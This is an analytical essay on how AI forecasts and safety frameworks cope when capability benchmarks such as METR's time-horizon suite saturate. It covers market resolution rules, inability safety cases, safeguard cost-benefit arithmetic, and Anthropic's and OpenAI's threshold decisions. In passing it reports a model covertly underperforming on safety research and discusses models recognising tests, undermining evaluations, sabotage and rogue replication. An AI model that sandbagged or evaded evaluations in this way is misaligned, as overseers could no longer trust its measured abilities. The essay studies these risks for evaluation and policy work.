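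### The rules of actual questions

Manifold's August 2026 question covered systems released by the end of that month and allowed two more months for results. It would be resolved using METR's "headline" figure, and the organiser could cancel the question if METR stopped publishing one and changed its tests too much. A trader who had seen the staff poll objected that a 40% chance of ambiguity "seems pretty bad".

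The possible answers included "16 to 24 hours" and "24 hours or more", and a result of "at least 16 hours" fits both. At one point, traders gave these answers probabilities of 16% and 5%. Scoring the market on the sum, 21%, gives a log score of −1.56. Choosing the lower range because the fitted value was 17.4 hours would count bets on the higher range as wrong, even though the evidence can't distinguish between the two.

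The question on the best horizon of 2026 instead lists thresholds from 6 to 50 hours, and each resolves as yes if METR's longest measurement exceeds it. The rules don't cover lower bounds or changes to the task suite. A measurement of "at least 16 hours" does not strictly establish a horizon of more than 16 hours. Under a literal reading of the rules, the November figure of 27 hours would resolve every threshold up to 24 hours as yes, regardless of which tasks produced it.

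METR can also have several figures for the same system. Manifold's market *Best AI time horizon by February 2026, per METR?* used the result for METR's most comprehensive set of tasks, as reported on 30 April. For Claude Opus 4.6 that was about 12 hours, in a range that traders had at one point given a 13% chance. METR's figure from private tasks alone, 7 hours 11 minutes, falls in a range given a 57% chance. The organiser fixed both the set of tasks and the date, which left little room for argument and settled that METR's correction of 3 March would count.

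Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* has the most detailed rules. A new suite can be used to resolve the question if it is a "clear successor" whose tasks are about as difficult as old ones of the same length. Eli Lifland, a member of the AI Futures Project, has the final say. It is hard to tell whether METR's November tasks meet that condition, because they may be harder for AI than old tasks of the same length. If they meet it, METR's doubling time of 3.6 months falls in a range to which traders gave a 17% probability. A judge who calculated the doubling time from the old 16-hour reading and the new 27-hour one would get more than ten months, in a range to which traders gave 5%.

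One trader asked what would happen if the measure became ambiguous. Another worked out that if METR published nothing after Opus 4.6, the rules would still give an answer of 3.7 months, based on the seven record-setting systems of the preceding year. Using the last good data avoids cancellation, but the answer then misses any acceleration after the test failed.

Other organisers rely on their own discretion. In mid-2026, traders on Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* gave a 96% chance that METR's horizon would exceed 20 hours, although METR had recently called measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The organiser had promised only to use "best judgement" in unclear cases. One such case arose on another item, about whether OpenAI's GPT-4o would remain free to use. The organiser had mistaken a paid account for a free one. A trader argued that the item should be cancelled because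 the model had left the free tier before the year began, but the organiser ruled "no".

Another option is to ask about a quantity that the suite can still measure. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked for the longest 80% horizon by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests. Three days before the survey closed, Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was reported as 3 hours 6 minutes. The question could still be scored, but this result was already close to both medians with more than seven months of the year left.

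The same reading applies to Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon*, which also concerns 80% reliability. One trader had preferred to bet on cancellation, doubting that METR would keep publishing once its 50% measure collapsed. The rule requires only that METR's estimate reach three hours, so a six-minute margin is enough for a yes, but it is weak evidence that the true horizon is above three hours.

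The institute's panel also gave dates for an 80% horizon of eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. From 3.1 hours, eight hours is only 1.4 doublings away, which would take five months at METR's latest pace, or ten at the older pace of one doubling every seven months. The experts may have expected a sharp slowdown or doubted that the benchmark would record the achievement, but we can't tell which from a single date.

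### Cotra's two forecasts

In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours, but Cotra chose a higher figure because recent progress might be faster. Cotra expected that a true horizon at the upper end of the forecast would be too long for METR to measure accurately.

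By March, Cotra no longer found it very plausible that AI agents would still struggle with 24-hour tasks half the time by December, and she guessed that their time horizon would be above 100 hours. At face value, METR's November figure of a 27-hour horizon supports the January forecast, because a system with that horizon and a slope like that of Opus 4.6 would still fail 48% of 24-hour tasks.

However, the two forecasts concern different quantities. The January forecast was for whatever time horizon METR reported, and Cotra recognised that METR would need new tasks to measure even a 24-hour horizon. The March guess was for the horizon on tasks like those already in the suite, if anyone could measure one that long.

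The log score shows how much depends on this difference. January's percentiles roughly fit a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 0.84 doublings. Cotra gave no range in March, so the table assumes a median of 100 hours and the same spread. For exact outcomes the score uses the height of the curve, so scores are comparable only within a row:

| Outcome | January forecast | March guess |
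|---|---|---|
| At least 16 hours | −0.28 | 0.00 |
| Exactly 27 hours | −0.77 | −3.27 |
| 27 hours, uncertain by a factor of 2.3 | −1.31 | −2.13 |
| 65 hours | −2.21 | −1.02 |

The spring reading slightly favours the March guess. A value of exactly 27 hours favours the January guess by about 12 to 1. Allowing for the error in human times that ErnestScribbler considers possible reduces those odds to about 2 to 1.

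The last row assumes that the new tasks are harder for AI, so that Opus 4.6 would have a horizon of about 5 hours on them instead of 12. At that ratio, 27 hours on the new tasks equals about 65 on the old ones, which favours the March guess by about 3 to 1.

The January median has so far been a good forecast of what METR would report. It is still unclear which forecast was closer on actual ability. Testing Opus 4.6 on the new tasks would help a great deal, since a result near 12 hours would favour the January forecast and one near 5 hours would favour the March one.

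### The AI Futures Project's changing evidence

The AI Futures Project revised both its dates and its methods during 2026. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of METR's revised suite and new readings.

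By August, the group was looking for alternatives to the time horizon. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explained that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. People also disagree strongly about how far the trend should bend upwards. The group therefore added forecasts based on AI revenue and on how much AI speeds up software engineers. The speed-up forecast extrapolates the speed-up minus one, so engineers who work 1.5 times as fast count as 0.5. Two doublings raise that to 2, which means they work three times as fast.

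The largest revision came on 10 November, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. At that stage, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, had previously put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher arriving before 2029 at 50%.

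The biggest reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which the group calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. Readers can't check the main input because of Anthropic's redactions.

By Bayes' rule, raising a 4% probability to 50% takes evidence 24 times as likely under the fast hypothesis as under the slow one. METR's estimate alone is hardly that strong, since METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3 or 3. A revision this large makes sense only if the forecasters also lost confidence in their model, and Lifland and colleagues discuss why the model may have been wrong. One of their new methods keeps only the model's simulated futures that match the 1.7 figure, and gives a median of February 2027. That puts too much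 trust in an uncertain number, and weighting every simulated future by how well it fits METR's whole range would be better. Their simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

The Superhuman AI Researcher has no ceiling as a forecasting target, because its definition doesn't mention a task suite. It will still be hard to score, because no company is likely to dismiss its researchers to find out whether it can manage without them. The forecast is also conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown, while the same update urges companies and governments to pause or slow development. If they do so because progress is fast, the condition fails and the forecast can't be scored, so anyone who expected slow progress again avoids being marked wrong. A second, unconditional probability could still be scored.

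### Wording that would have avoided the problem

In January 2026, an organiser could have asked three linked questions about METR's horizon. To convert between suites, the third uses systems well below the old ceiling, where the old measurements were more reliable:

1. What is the longest 50% time horizon that METR will have published for any AI system by 31 December 2026, on any task suite? METR's central estimate on that date counts, including corrections. If METR gives only a lower bound, the organiser will score each forecaster on the total probability given to horizons at or above it.
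2. On that date, will METR still publish central estimates for the best systems on its January 2026 suite, publish only bounds for them, have moved to another suite, or have stopped publishing horizons?
3. What will be the longest true 50% horizon of any publicly available system on that date, for tasks like those in the January 2026 suite? If METR has changed suites, the organiser will multiply the new figure by the median ratio of old to new horizons, using systems with results on both and old horizons of one to eight hours. If there are fewer than three such systems, or METR gives no usable figure, three judges named in advance will publish a probability for each range of horizons by 30 June 2027, and the organiser will weight the scores by those probabilities.

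The organiser will not cancel any of these questions because METR's tests have become too easy, changed or ended.

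## When a dangerous capability cannot be ruled out

A developer has to choose safeguards for a new system before anyone uses it, even if no test can show what the system can do, whereas a forecaster whose measure fails can let judges settle the question months later. Developers usually make this choice through what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls if-then commitments, under which the developer applies stronger safeguards if a system reaches a capability threshold. Testing may show that the system has crossed the threshold, rule this out by showing with enough confidence that it has not, or leave the developer unable to show either.

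### Why saturation removes the reassuring result first

Nobody can safely ask a system to develop a bioweapon, so evaluators use proxy tasks, which are harmless exercises that a system with the dangerous ability should manage. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) gives the example of scoring above 50% on a set of questions about bioweapon development. A system that fails probably can't guide anyone through the whole process, but passing shows only that it has some of the knowledge, since making a weapon also takes materials and laboratory skill. Clymer and colleagues consider a dangerous ability easy to demonstrate because the system only has to perform the tasks, but this is true only if the tasks are nearly as hard as causing the harm itself.

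Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new system has the ability. A system with the ability would pass the proxy test 95% of the time, and one without it would pass 40% of the time. A failure then lowers the probability from 10% to 0.9%, while a pass raises it only to 21%. Now suppose the test saturates, so that systems without the ability also pass 95% of the time. The probability then stays at 10% whatever the result, so the test no longer provides evidence of either safety or danger.

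Anthropic (2026) described being in this position with biology when it revised its safety framework in February. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. The company also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the end. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision at Anthropic, calls this the "grey zone". He writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company had been in it for over nine months and that he expects such periods to be long.

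### The inability argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, observed that developers of the time mostly relied on one kind, the inability argument. As *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) puts it, the system is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. The argument has four premises:

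1. Causing the harm requires ability X.
2. A system with ability X would succeed on test T.
3. The system fails test T.
4. The test drew out the system's best performance.

The third and fourth premises together show that the system cannot do T. It follows from the second premise that the system lacks X, and from the first that it cannot cause the harm.

To support the first premise, a developer has to think of the ways a system could cause harm, and may miss some. Goemans and colleagues suggest starting with the easiest routes to harm, because a system that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. They see no way to list the routes in advance for cyberattacks unlike any seen before, and propose watching for new attacks after release.

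The second premise fails if the test is a poor stand-in for the harm. For example, if a task is faulty, even a system with the dangerous ability would fail it. Goemans and colleagues also warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks the system does badly on, and recommend that outsiders check the selection.

For the fourth premise, both safety-case papers recommend fine-tuning the system on human demonstrations of the task. If it still fails, it probably lacks the ability. But a hostile government may have better training data than the evaluator, and a system may be able to do the task by a method the demonstrations don't cover. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the systems of the time were very unlikely to underperform on purpose. OpenAI's 2026 finding that GPT-6 Astra covertly did worse work on some safety research makes that assumption harder to defend.

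Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, and suggest that attaching probabilities would be an improvement. If each of the four premises has an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only 81%. That does not mean the system has a 19% chance of being dangerous, because it may be harmless even if the argument for its harmlessness is faulty.

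### The gap that cleared GPT-5

METR's August 2025 assessment of GPT-5 is an example of this argument in practice. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), METR spent three weeks on the assessment and tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold. It also judged GPT-5 unlikely to be able to mislead researchers about its abilities in a significant, strategic way, sabotage AI development, or carry out "rogue replication", which means acquiring and keeping the resources to run without human control. METR tentatively found that these conclusions held with some margin, so they would probably survive another improvement as large as the one from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5.

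The third premise was easy to establish. GPT-5's 50% time horizon was a little over two hours, with a 95% interval from 65 minutes to four and a half hours. METR found at least seven tasks that GPT-5 never completed and was confident that these failures reflected real limits on its ability, not faults in the tasks. For the fourth premise, METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning in 789 runs and found no clear evidence of deliberate underperformance. OpenAI said in its answers to METR's checklist that nobody had suppressed the relevant abilities and that no known technique would drastically improve the results.

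None of this evidence was conclusive. GPT-5 sometimes recognised that it was in a test, and once it correctly named the exact task. METR acknowledged that a sufficiently capable model could have undermined the evaluation. The conclusion was still reasonable because GPT-5's measured ability was so far below the dangerous level that moderate errors would not have changed the conclusion.

In November 2025, METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for rogue replication or a tenfold research speed-up. GPT-5's central estimate was about a ninth of that, and the top of its interval was less than a quarter. METR also tried less reassuring assumptions for the newer model. Counting its cheating as success and removing seven faulty tasks roughly doubled its horizon, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 5 hours 15 minutes, still only about a quarter of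 20 hours.

Another reason METR thought 20 hours was safe was that AI agents usually did worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks. Some could solve hour-long coding problems but made disastrous errors when stocking a vending machine. A system that could replicate in secret would therefore probably do very well on METR's tasks, as the second premise requires.

The third premise cannot be supported when a system reaches the limit of what the test suite can measure. To find that limit, METR calculated the time horizon of a hypothetical agent that matched the best result any real system had achieved on each task. The horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. The suite could therefore show that a system with a three-hour horizon was well below 20 hours, but it had few tasks that a system with a 15-hour horizon would fail. METR's test of Claude Mythos Preview,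 seven months after the GPT-5 assessment, gave only "at least 16 hours". That result could not have supported the argument, even if the other three premises were as well supported as they had been for GPT-5.

Harder tasks can restore the third premise, because systems fail them, but the evaluator must then show again that a dangerous system would pass. On METR's November 2026 tasks, systems had time horizons of up to 27 hours, above the 20 hours METR had judged safe in 2025. A developer would therefore need a new argument for why 27 hours is safe. The result doesn't show that these systems are dangerous, since METR never said that danger begins at 20 hours.

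### When safeguards are worth their cost

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several developers could not rule out dangerous capabilities in their models in 2025 and added safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI, for example, had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards for that level of capability anyway. The argument for this precaution is that a developer can later remove an unnecessary safeguard but can't recall a stolen model or undo an attack.

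That does not justify every precaution. A safeguard is worth its cost when

p × harm avoided > cost

where p is the probability that the system has the dangerous ability, and the harm avoided is what the safeguard would prevent if it does. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, offer a way to estimate the harm. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract what would have happened without AI. They scale the result by how people can get access to the system. Public access through a developer's servers counts as 1, restricted access as less, and releasing the model for anyone to download can count as more.

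Suppose attackers make 40 serious attempts a year, and a system with the dangerous ability would raise their chance of success from 1% to 2%. Each success does $1 billion of damage, a threshold California's frontier AI law uses to define catastrophic risk. The system would then add $400 million of expected harm a year. Suppose also that restricting access costs $20 million a year and cuts exposure to a quarter of its unrestricted level. The restriction would then avoid $300 million of expected harm a year.

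| Result of the proxy test | Probability of the ability | Expected harm avoided | Worth $20 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail, before saturation | 0.9% | $3 million | No |
| Pass, before saturation | 21% | $63 million | Yes |
| Pass or fail, after saturation | 10% | $30 million | Yes |

The restriction is worthwhile if the probability that the system is dangerous is above 6.7%. A saturated test provides no evidence that the system is dangerous, but the restriction is still worthwhile because nothing has lowered the original probability of 10%.

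Real estimates are much less certain. Anterola and colleagues call their own figures for cyberattacks illustrative, and found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to give a figure. In the example, the break-even probability would fall to 0.67% if the harm were ten times larger and rise to 67% if it were ten times smaller. Goemans and colleagues avoid numerical risk thresholds because, they argue, these would suggest more rigour than anyone can currently achieve. The rule still helps people who disagree find out whether they differ over the system's ability, the size of the harm or the cost of the safeguard.

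The developer bears the $20 million, while most of the harm would fall on other people. A developer that expected to bear only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost business, would weigh its $3 million share against the $20 million and leave access open.

### The safety margin

A safety margin is the distance between the level that triggers action and the level thought dangerous. One reason to keep a margin is that abilities grow while a developer tests its systems and prepares its response. If that takes m months and the best horizon doubles every d months, the developer has to act at

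trigger = dangerous level / 2^(m/d)

If a developer needs six months to test and respond, and ability doubles every 3.6 months, ability grows about 3.2-fold in that time. If danger begins at 51 hours, the developer must act at 16 hours, the limit of METR's January 2026 suite. The suite can therefore give enough warning only for thresholds up to about 51 hours. For a threshold of 100 hours, the developer should act at 31 hours, but the suite can't show when a system reaches that level. The developer could still act at 16 hours, but that would be three and a half months earlier than the six-month margin requires.

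The trigger depends heavily on the pace of progress and the speed of the response. For a dangerous level of 100 hours:

| Time to test and respond | Trigger if horizons double every 7 months | Trigger if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 74 hours | 56 hours |
| 6 months | 55 hours | 31 hours |
| 12 months | 30 hours | 10 hours |

Only the 10-hour trigger lies within the suite's reliable range. A slower response lowers the trigger to a level the suite can measure, but it requires acting while systems are much weaker.

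METR noted that if it had found serious risks in GPT-5, the best time to respond would already have passed, because a dangerous system can do damage before its public release, either inside the company or after someone steals it. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR assumed that OpenAI might have been using similar systems internally 60 days before release. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, abilities grow about 1.5-fold in 60 days, which takes up much of a 3.2-fold margin.

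The margin METR stated for GPT-5 was also about 1.5-fold, since the system card lists o3's horizon as an hour and a half. That would cover two months of growth at the latest pace, or four months if the horizon doubles every seven months, as it did earlier. METR later said it would be better to define a margin by calendar time or computing power, because measuring future progress by its own result is circular.

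The formula assumes exact measurement and smooth growth. If a system's true horizon could be twice the measured one, a developer with a 51-hour threshold has to act when the measured horizon reaches eight hours. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 20 hours, so a developer using that figure would already have had to act on that system. Progress can also come in jumps, such as the 2.5-fold rise from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 within three months. A 3.2-fold margin covers one such jump but not two in six months.

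### Objections to precaution

Most precautions taken when a dangerous capability has a 10% probability will turn out to have been unnecessary. Karnofsky worries that if safeguards are very burdensome and bring only modest benefits, staff may follow the letter of a rule and ignore its purpose, and people may turn against safety work altogether. He thinks that if one company paused without convincing evidence of danger, others would mostly see it as "crying wolf".

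This is a good argument against expensive precautions, and the cost rule already allows for it. In the example, a 10% probability justifies a $20 million restriction on access, but it would not justify a $500 million pause unless the harm were much larger. Some false alarms are also just early. If a developer's best system is two doublings below the threshold, its successors will cross the threshold in about seven months if the latest pace continues, and they will need the safeguards then.

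The complaint that such a precaution may never end is harder to answer. A saturated test can't show that the risk is low, and Anthropic's laboratory trial took so long that newer models came out before it finished. A developer can say in advance what would end the precaution, such as a validated harder test that the system fails. But that test may never exist, and the safeguards for the newest systems may in practice be permanent, so it is more important to choose ones that are cheap to keep running.

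Precaution also gives the company more discretion. When tests can't settle the matter, someone has to choose p, and a manager who wants to release a system can choose 3%. In the example, that reduces the expected benefit of the restriction to $9 million, and the restriction no longer seems worthwhile. The company could publish its estimate and reasons, but outsiders would still lack much of the evidence. Clymer and colleagues propose that independent experts make the argument that the system is dangerous in a "risk case", which regulators would read alongside the developer's safety case. The developer would then have to defend its 3% against people with no stake in the release.

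Some fear that companies will stop building better tests if they can simply say they don't know whether a system is dangerous. Whether they do depends on what a developer must do in that case. If it may release the system without safeguards, a better test can only cause it trouble. If it must apply safeguards, a test that rules out the danger saves it money. Even at $300 an hour, the 3,200 hours of timed work for 50 new 32-hour tasks would cost less than $1 million, compared with $20 million a year for safeguards. The developer could still build a test that its system will fail for irrelevant reasons, so outsiders would have to check that a system with the dangerous capability would pass.

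### Whether to keep fixed thresholds

When it is hard to show that a system is incapable of causing harm, developers could argue from their safeguards instead. Clymer and colleagues compare the possible arguments to reasons a diamond might be safe from a robber: the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control), or doesn't steal (trustworthiness). Developers who argue from control accept that the system could cause harm if unrestricted, and try to show that neither users nor the system can get around the restrictions.

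METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* covers whether a developer's internal agents could do serious harm without anyone noticing, what the company's past incidents reveal about alignment, and how much AI is speeding up its research. This approach doesn't require a task that the system fails. But a control argument still depends on how capable the testers are. If they can't get past the safeguards, either the safeguards are strong or the testers are weaker than a real attacker or the system itself. The second explanation becomes harder to dismiss as systems become more capable.

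Karnofsky argues for regular risk reports instead of binding thresholds. Anthropic's earlier framework would have required the company to pause or slow down if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. This would have greatly harmed the company and, in his view, brought little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions. If a report only describes the current level of risk, the company can answer honestly with less harm to itself. Karnofsky also came to doubt that any single threshold would come early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough to persuade governments to act.

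Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, take the problem of incentives seriously but argue that a company that drops its promise to pause faces less outside pressure. Breaking such a promise would attract public scrutiny and perhaps regulators. The company would not face the same reaction if it reported that the risk was unacceptable and defended the release anyway. It also sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and its reports get independent review only in narrow circumstances. On balance, they still prefer an honest account of the constraints to a promise that nobody will keep.

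Critics in the comments on Karnofsky's post say that the if-then structure was the main reason many people trusted these frameworks, and that some made career decisions because of it. One adds that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. This criticism applies equally to the old thresholds and the new reports, since Anthropic could always revise both. A fixed threshold gives real protection only when someone outside the company can enforce it.

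Anterola and colleagues want to keep thresholds for that reason, but make them common to all companies and open to audit. OpenAI's cyber threshold currently depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on the expected harm, so the same model can cross one and not the other. A company with a vague threshold can release sooner while appearing to meet the same standard, which pressures its competitors to do the same. A shared minimum would reduce that pressure. For AI that automates research, the paper proposes a threshold based on whether a model breaks the existing trend in AI progress. This threshold is not limited by a hardest task, but the benchmarks used to measure the trend can still saturate.

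A threshold can also remain usable after its test saturates if the developer has to show that its model is below the threshold. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed a model to keep the lighter safeguards only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Under that rule, a perfect score on a saturated test is enough to require stronger safeguards, because the developer can no longer show the distance. The policy's wording doesn't specify how far is sufficient, but the margin formula gives a minimum. If a response takes six months and progress continues at the latest pace, the dangerous level must be at least 3.2 times the system's ability.

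## How safety frameworks and laws have dealt with thresholds they cannot verify

Since May 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all had to decide how to release systems that came close to a capability threshold, or that their tests could no longer show to be below one. Each company wrote its own thresholds, ran most of the tests and decided what to do when the results were unclear. Most laws passed so far leave these decisions to the companies but require them to explain what they decide.

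### Claude Opus 4

Until May 2025, Anthropic released all its systems under AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), its baseline. ASL-2 includes training systems to refuse dangerous requests and protecting their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from opportunistic thieves. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy required the stricter ASL-3 unless Anthropic had determined that a system was sufficiently far below the capability thresholds. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training obtain biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

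In one test, Anthropic gave people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. According to the Claude Opus 4 system card, people with only the internet scored 25% on average, and people who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. In Anthropic's threat models, a fivefold increase counted as a significant added risk, and an increase of up to 2.8 times counted as acceptable. The result was only slightly below 2.8 and the groups were small, so Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold.

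Under the policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, Jared Kaplan, made the final decision. They released Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a "precautionary and provisional" step, and Anthropic said it might remove the safeguards if further study showed they were unnecessary. If the policy had required proof of danger, Anthropic could have released Opus 4 under ASL-2. Preparation also made the precaution easier. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began work on the safeguards in anticipation of later systems, although Claude Sonnet 3.7, its best system before Opus 4, did not need them.

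Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* objects that Anthropic promised in 2023 to define the next level, ASL-4, before its systems reached ASL-3. Anthropic had set higher thresholds for weapons and AI research by then, and it ruled out that Opus 4 had reached either one, but it had not fully specified the safeguards those thresholds would require.

Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, criticised a different change, Anthropic's narrowing of the ASL-3 security standard eight days before the release. The company's version history records that the standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and the new wording excluded sophisticated insiders more generally. This is the more serious criticism, because a precaution protects less if the company can relax the safeguards just before they apply.

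### Staff judgement on AI research

In March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into two. A system would cross the lower threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress.

By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests for the lower threshold. Anthropic acknowledged in the system card that these tests no longer helped to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought better scaffolding could enable Opus 4.6 to replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

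Sixteen answers are a small sample. By the same arithmetic as for a perfect test score, they are compatible with up to 17% of similar employees saying yes. METR also objected to the small sample in the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. A survey also records what people believe about a system, not an observed failure on a task.

As a precaution, Anthropic also published the report that its policy would have required if Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold. The report covered the risk that the system might sabotage the company's work, which Anthropic judged to be very low but not negligible. Because Anthropic wrote the report anyway, a wrong answer to the survey question would have mattered less.

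The survey for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, was less reassuring. One of 18 employees thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that follow-up conversations would have lowered these numbers. But the answers no longer determined whether the model had crossed the threshold, because Anthropic had by then changed the threshold to a doubling in the pace of AI progress.

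Anthropic employees estimated that Mythos Preview sped up their own work about fourfold. Anthropic argued that this was far from enough to double the pace of progress, for reasons like those Cotra later gave, and concluded that the system had not crossed the new threshold. It was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier system. METR's October estimate of the company's pace was too uncertain to settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then.

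### Anthropic's rewritten policy

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February 2026, less than three weeks after releasing Opus 4.6. The main changes affect what follows from an unclear result:

| | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| AI research threshold | Automating an entry-level researcher, then dramatic acceleration | Doubling the pace of AI progress |
| What Anthropic has to show | That a system is sufficiently far below the threshold | How large it thinks the risk is, and why |
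| If it cannot meet the required standard | Pause or slow down | Report the risk and defend the decision |
| Role of thresholds | Conditions for the company's own releases | Largely recommendations for the whole industry |

The thresholds now appear in a table of what Anthropic thinks the whole industry would need to do to keep catastrophic risks reliably low. Anthropic separates these recommendations from its own commitments, arguing that a developer that pauses alone may leave the lead to less careful competitors. It kept a narrower promise to delay development if it judges that it is ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

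Anthropic had a good reason to change the research threshold. It is hard to test whether a system can "replace" a junior employee, because companies rarely hire one AI to fill one job, and a system might transform research without resembling any particular employee. The pace of progress is closer to the actual concern, but measuring it takes months of data, most of which Anthropic holds. Under the earlier threshold, an outsider with access to the system could at least have tested it on an entry-level researcher's tasks.

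Williams and Freund count 11 more companies that have followed with similar frameworks since Anthropic published the first in 2023, and note that lawmakers in California, New York and the EU built on them. They think the effect of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy will depend partly on how the other companies respond. If those companies also replace conditions with descriptions of risk, a saturated test will seldom stop a release anywhere.

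### OpenAI's "High" ratings without proof

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a High system until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a Critical system, it must also do so during development, whether or not it plans a release. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

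In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can use a web browser and other tools, as having High capability in biology. A system meets that threshold if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI said in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this and was taking a precautionary approach. The safeguards included monitoring for dangerous requests and banning users who made them.

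More than a year later, the evidence was still unclear. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for four tests of laboratory knowledge, each with a threshold based on how well experts do:

| Test | Threshold | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63% | 90% |
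| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct because a system that declines to answer might know the answer, so the last column is an upper bound on the score. In the tacit-knowledge test, this adds 16 of the 60 questions to the score and puts it above the threshold. OpenAI thinks the last two tests may be saturated and is considering retiring them. It kept the High rating as a precaution and said that further laboratory studies might change it. GPT-6.2 Astra received the same rating in November, 16 months after ChatGPT agent, so the precaution, which OpenAI first took without definitive evidence, has in practice become permanent.

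OpenAI ruled out the Critical level in biology because GPT-6 Astra stayed below the thresholds on four newer tests. It also ran these tests on a version without the usual refusals, which removes one cause of low scores. But OpenAI acknowledges that the thresholds were difficult to set, and it based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. On one test, which asks a system to predict how well altered viruses package their genetic material, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, so a slightly lower threshold would have changed the result.

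OpenAI made a similar decision about cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. A model at the High level can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automatically find and exploit serious software flaws. OpenAI again had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this but could not rule it out, so it applied the safeguards against misuse.

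The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California law with this release. It argued that the framework also required safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully, and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement covered only systems that also had long-range autonomy. It had no definitive way to measure that autonomy, but said that proxy tests and its experts' judgement indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it. OpenAI therefore resolved this uncertainty in favour of release after resolving the other in favour of caution, and its framework did not clearly require it to treat the two alike.

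Critics had already objected to how much freedom the framework gives OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reports that the April 2025 version divided safety experts, some of whom praised OpenAI for publishing it. One disputed clause lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI writes in the framework that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

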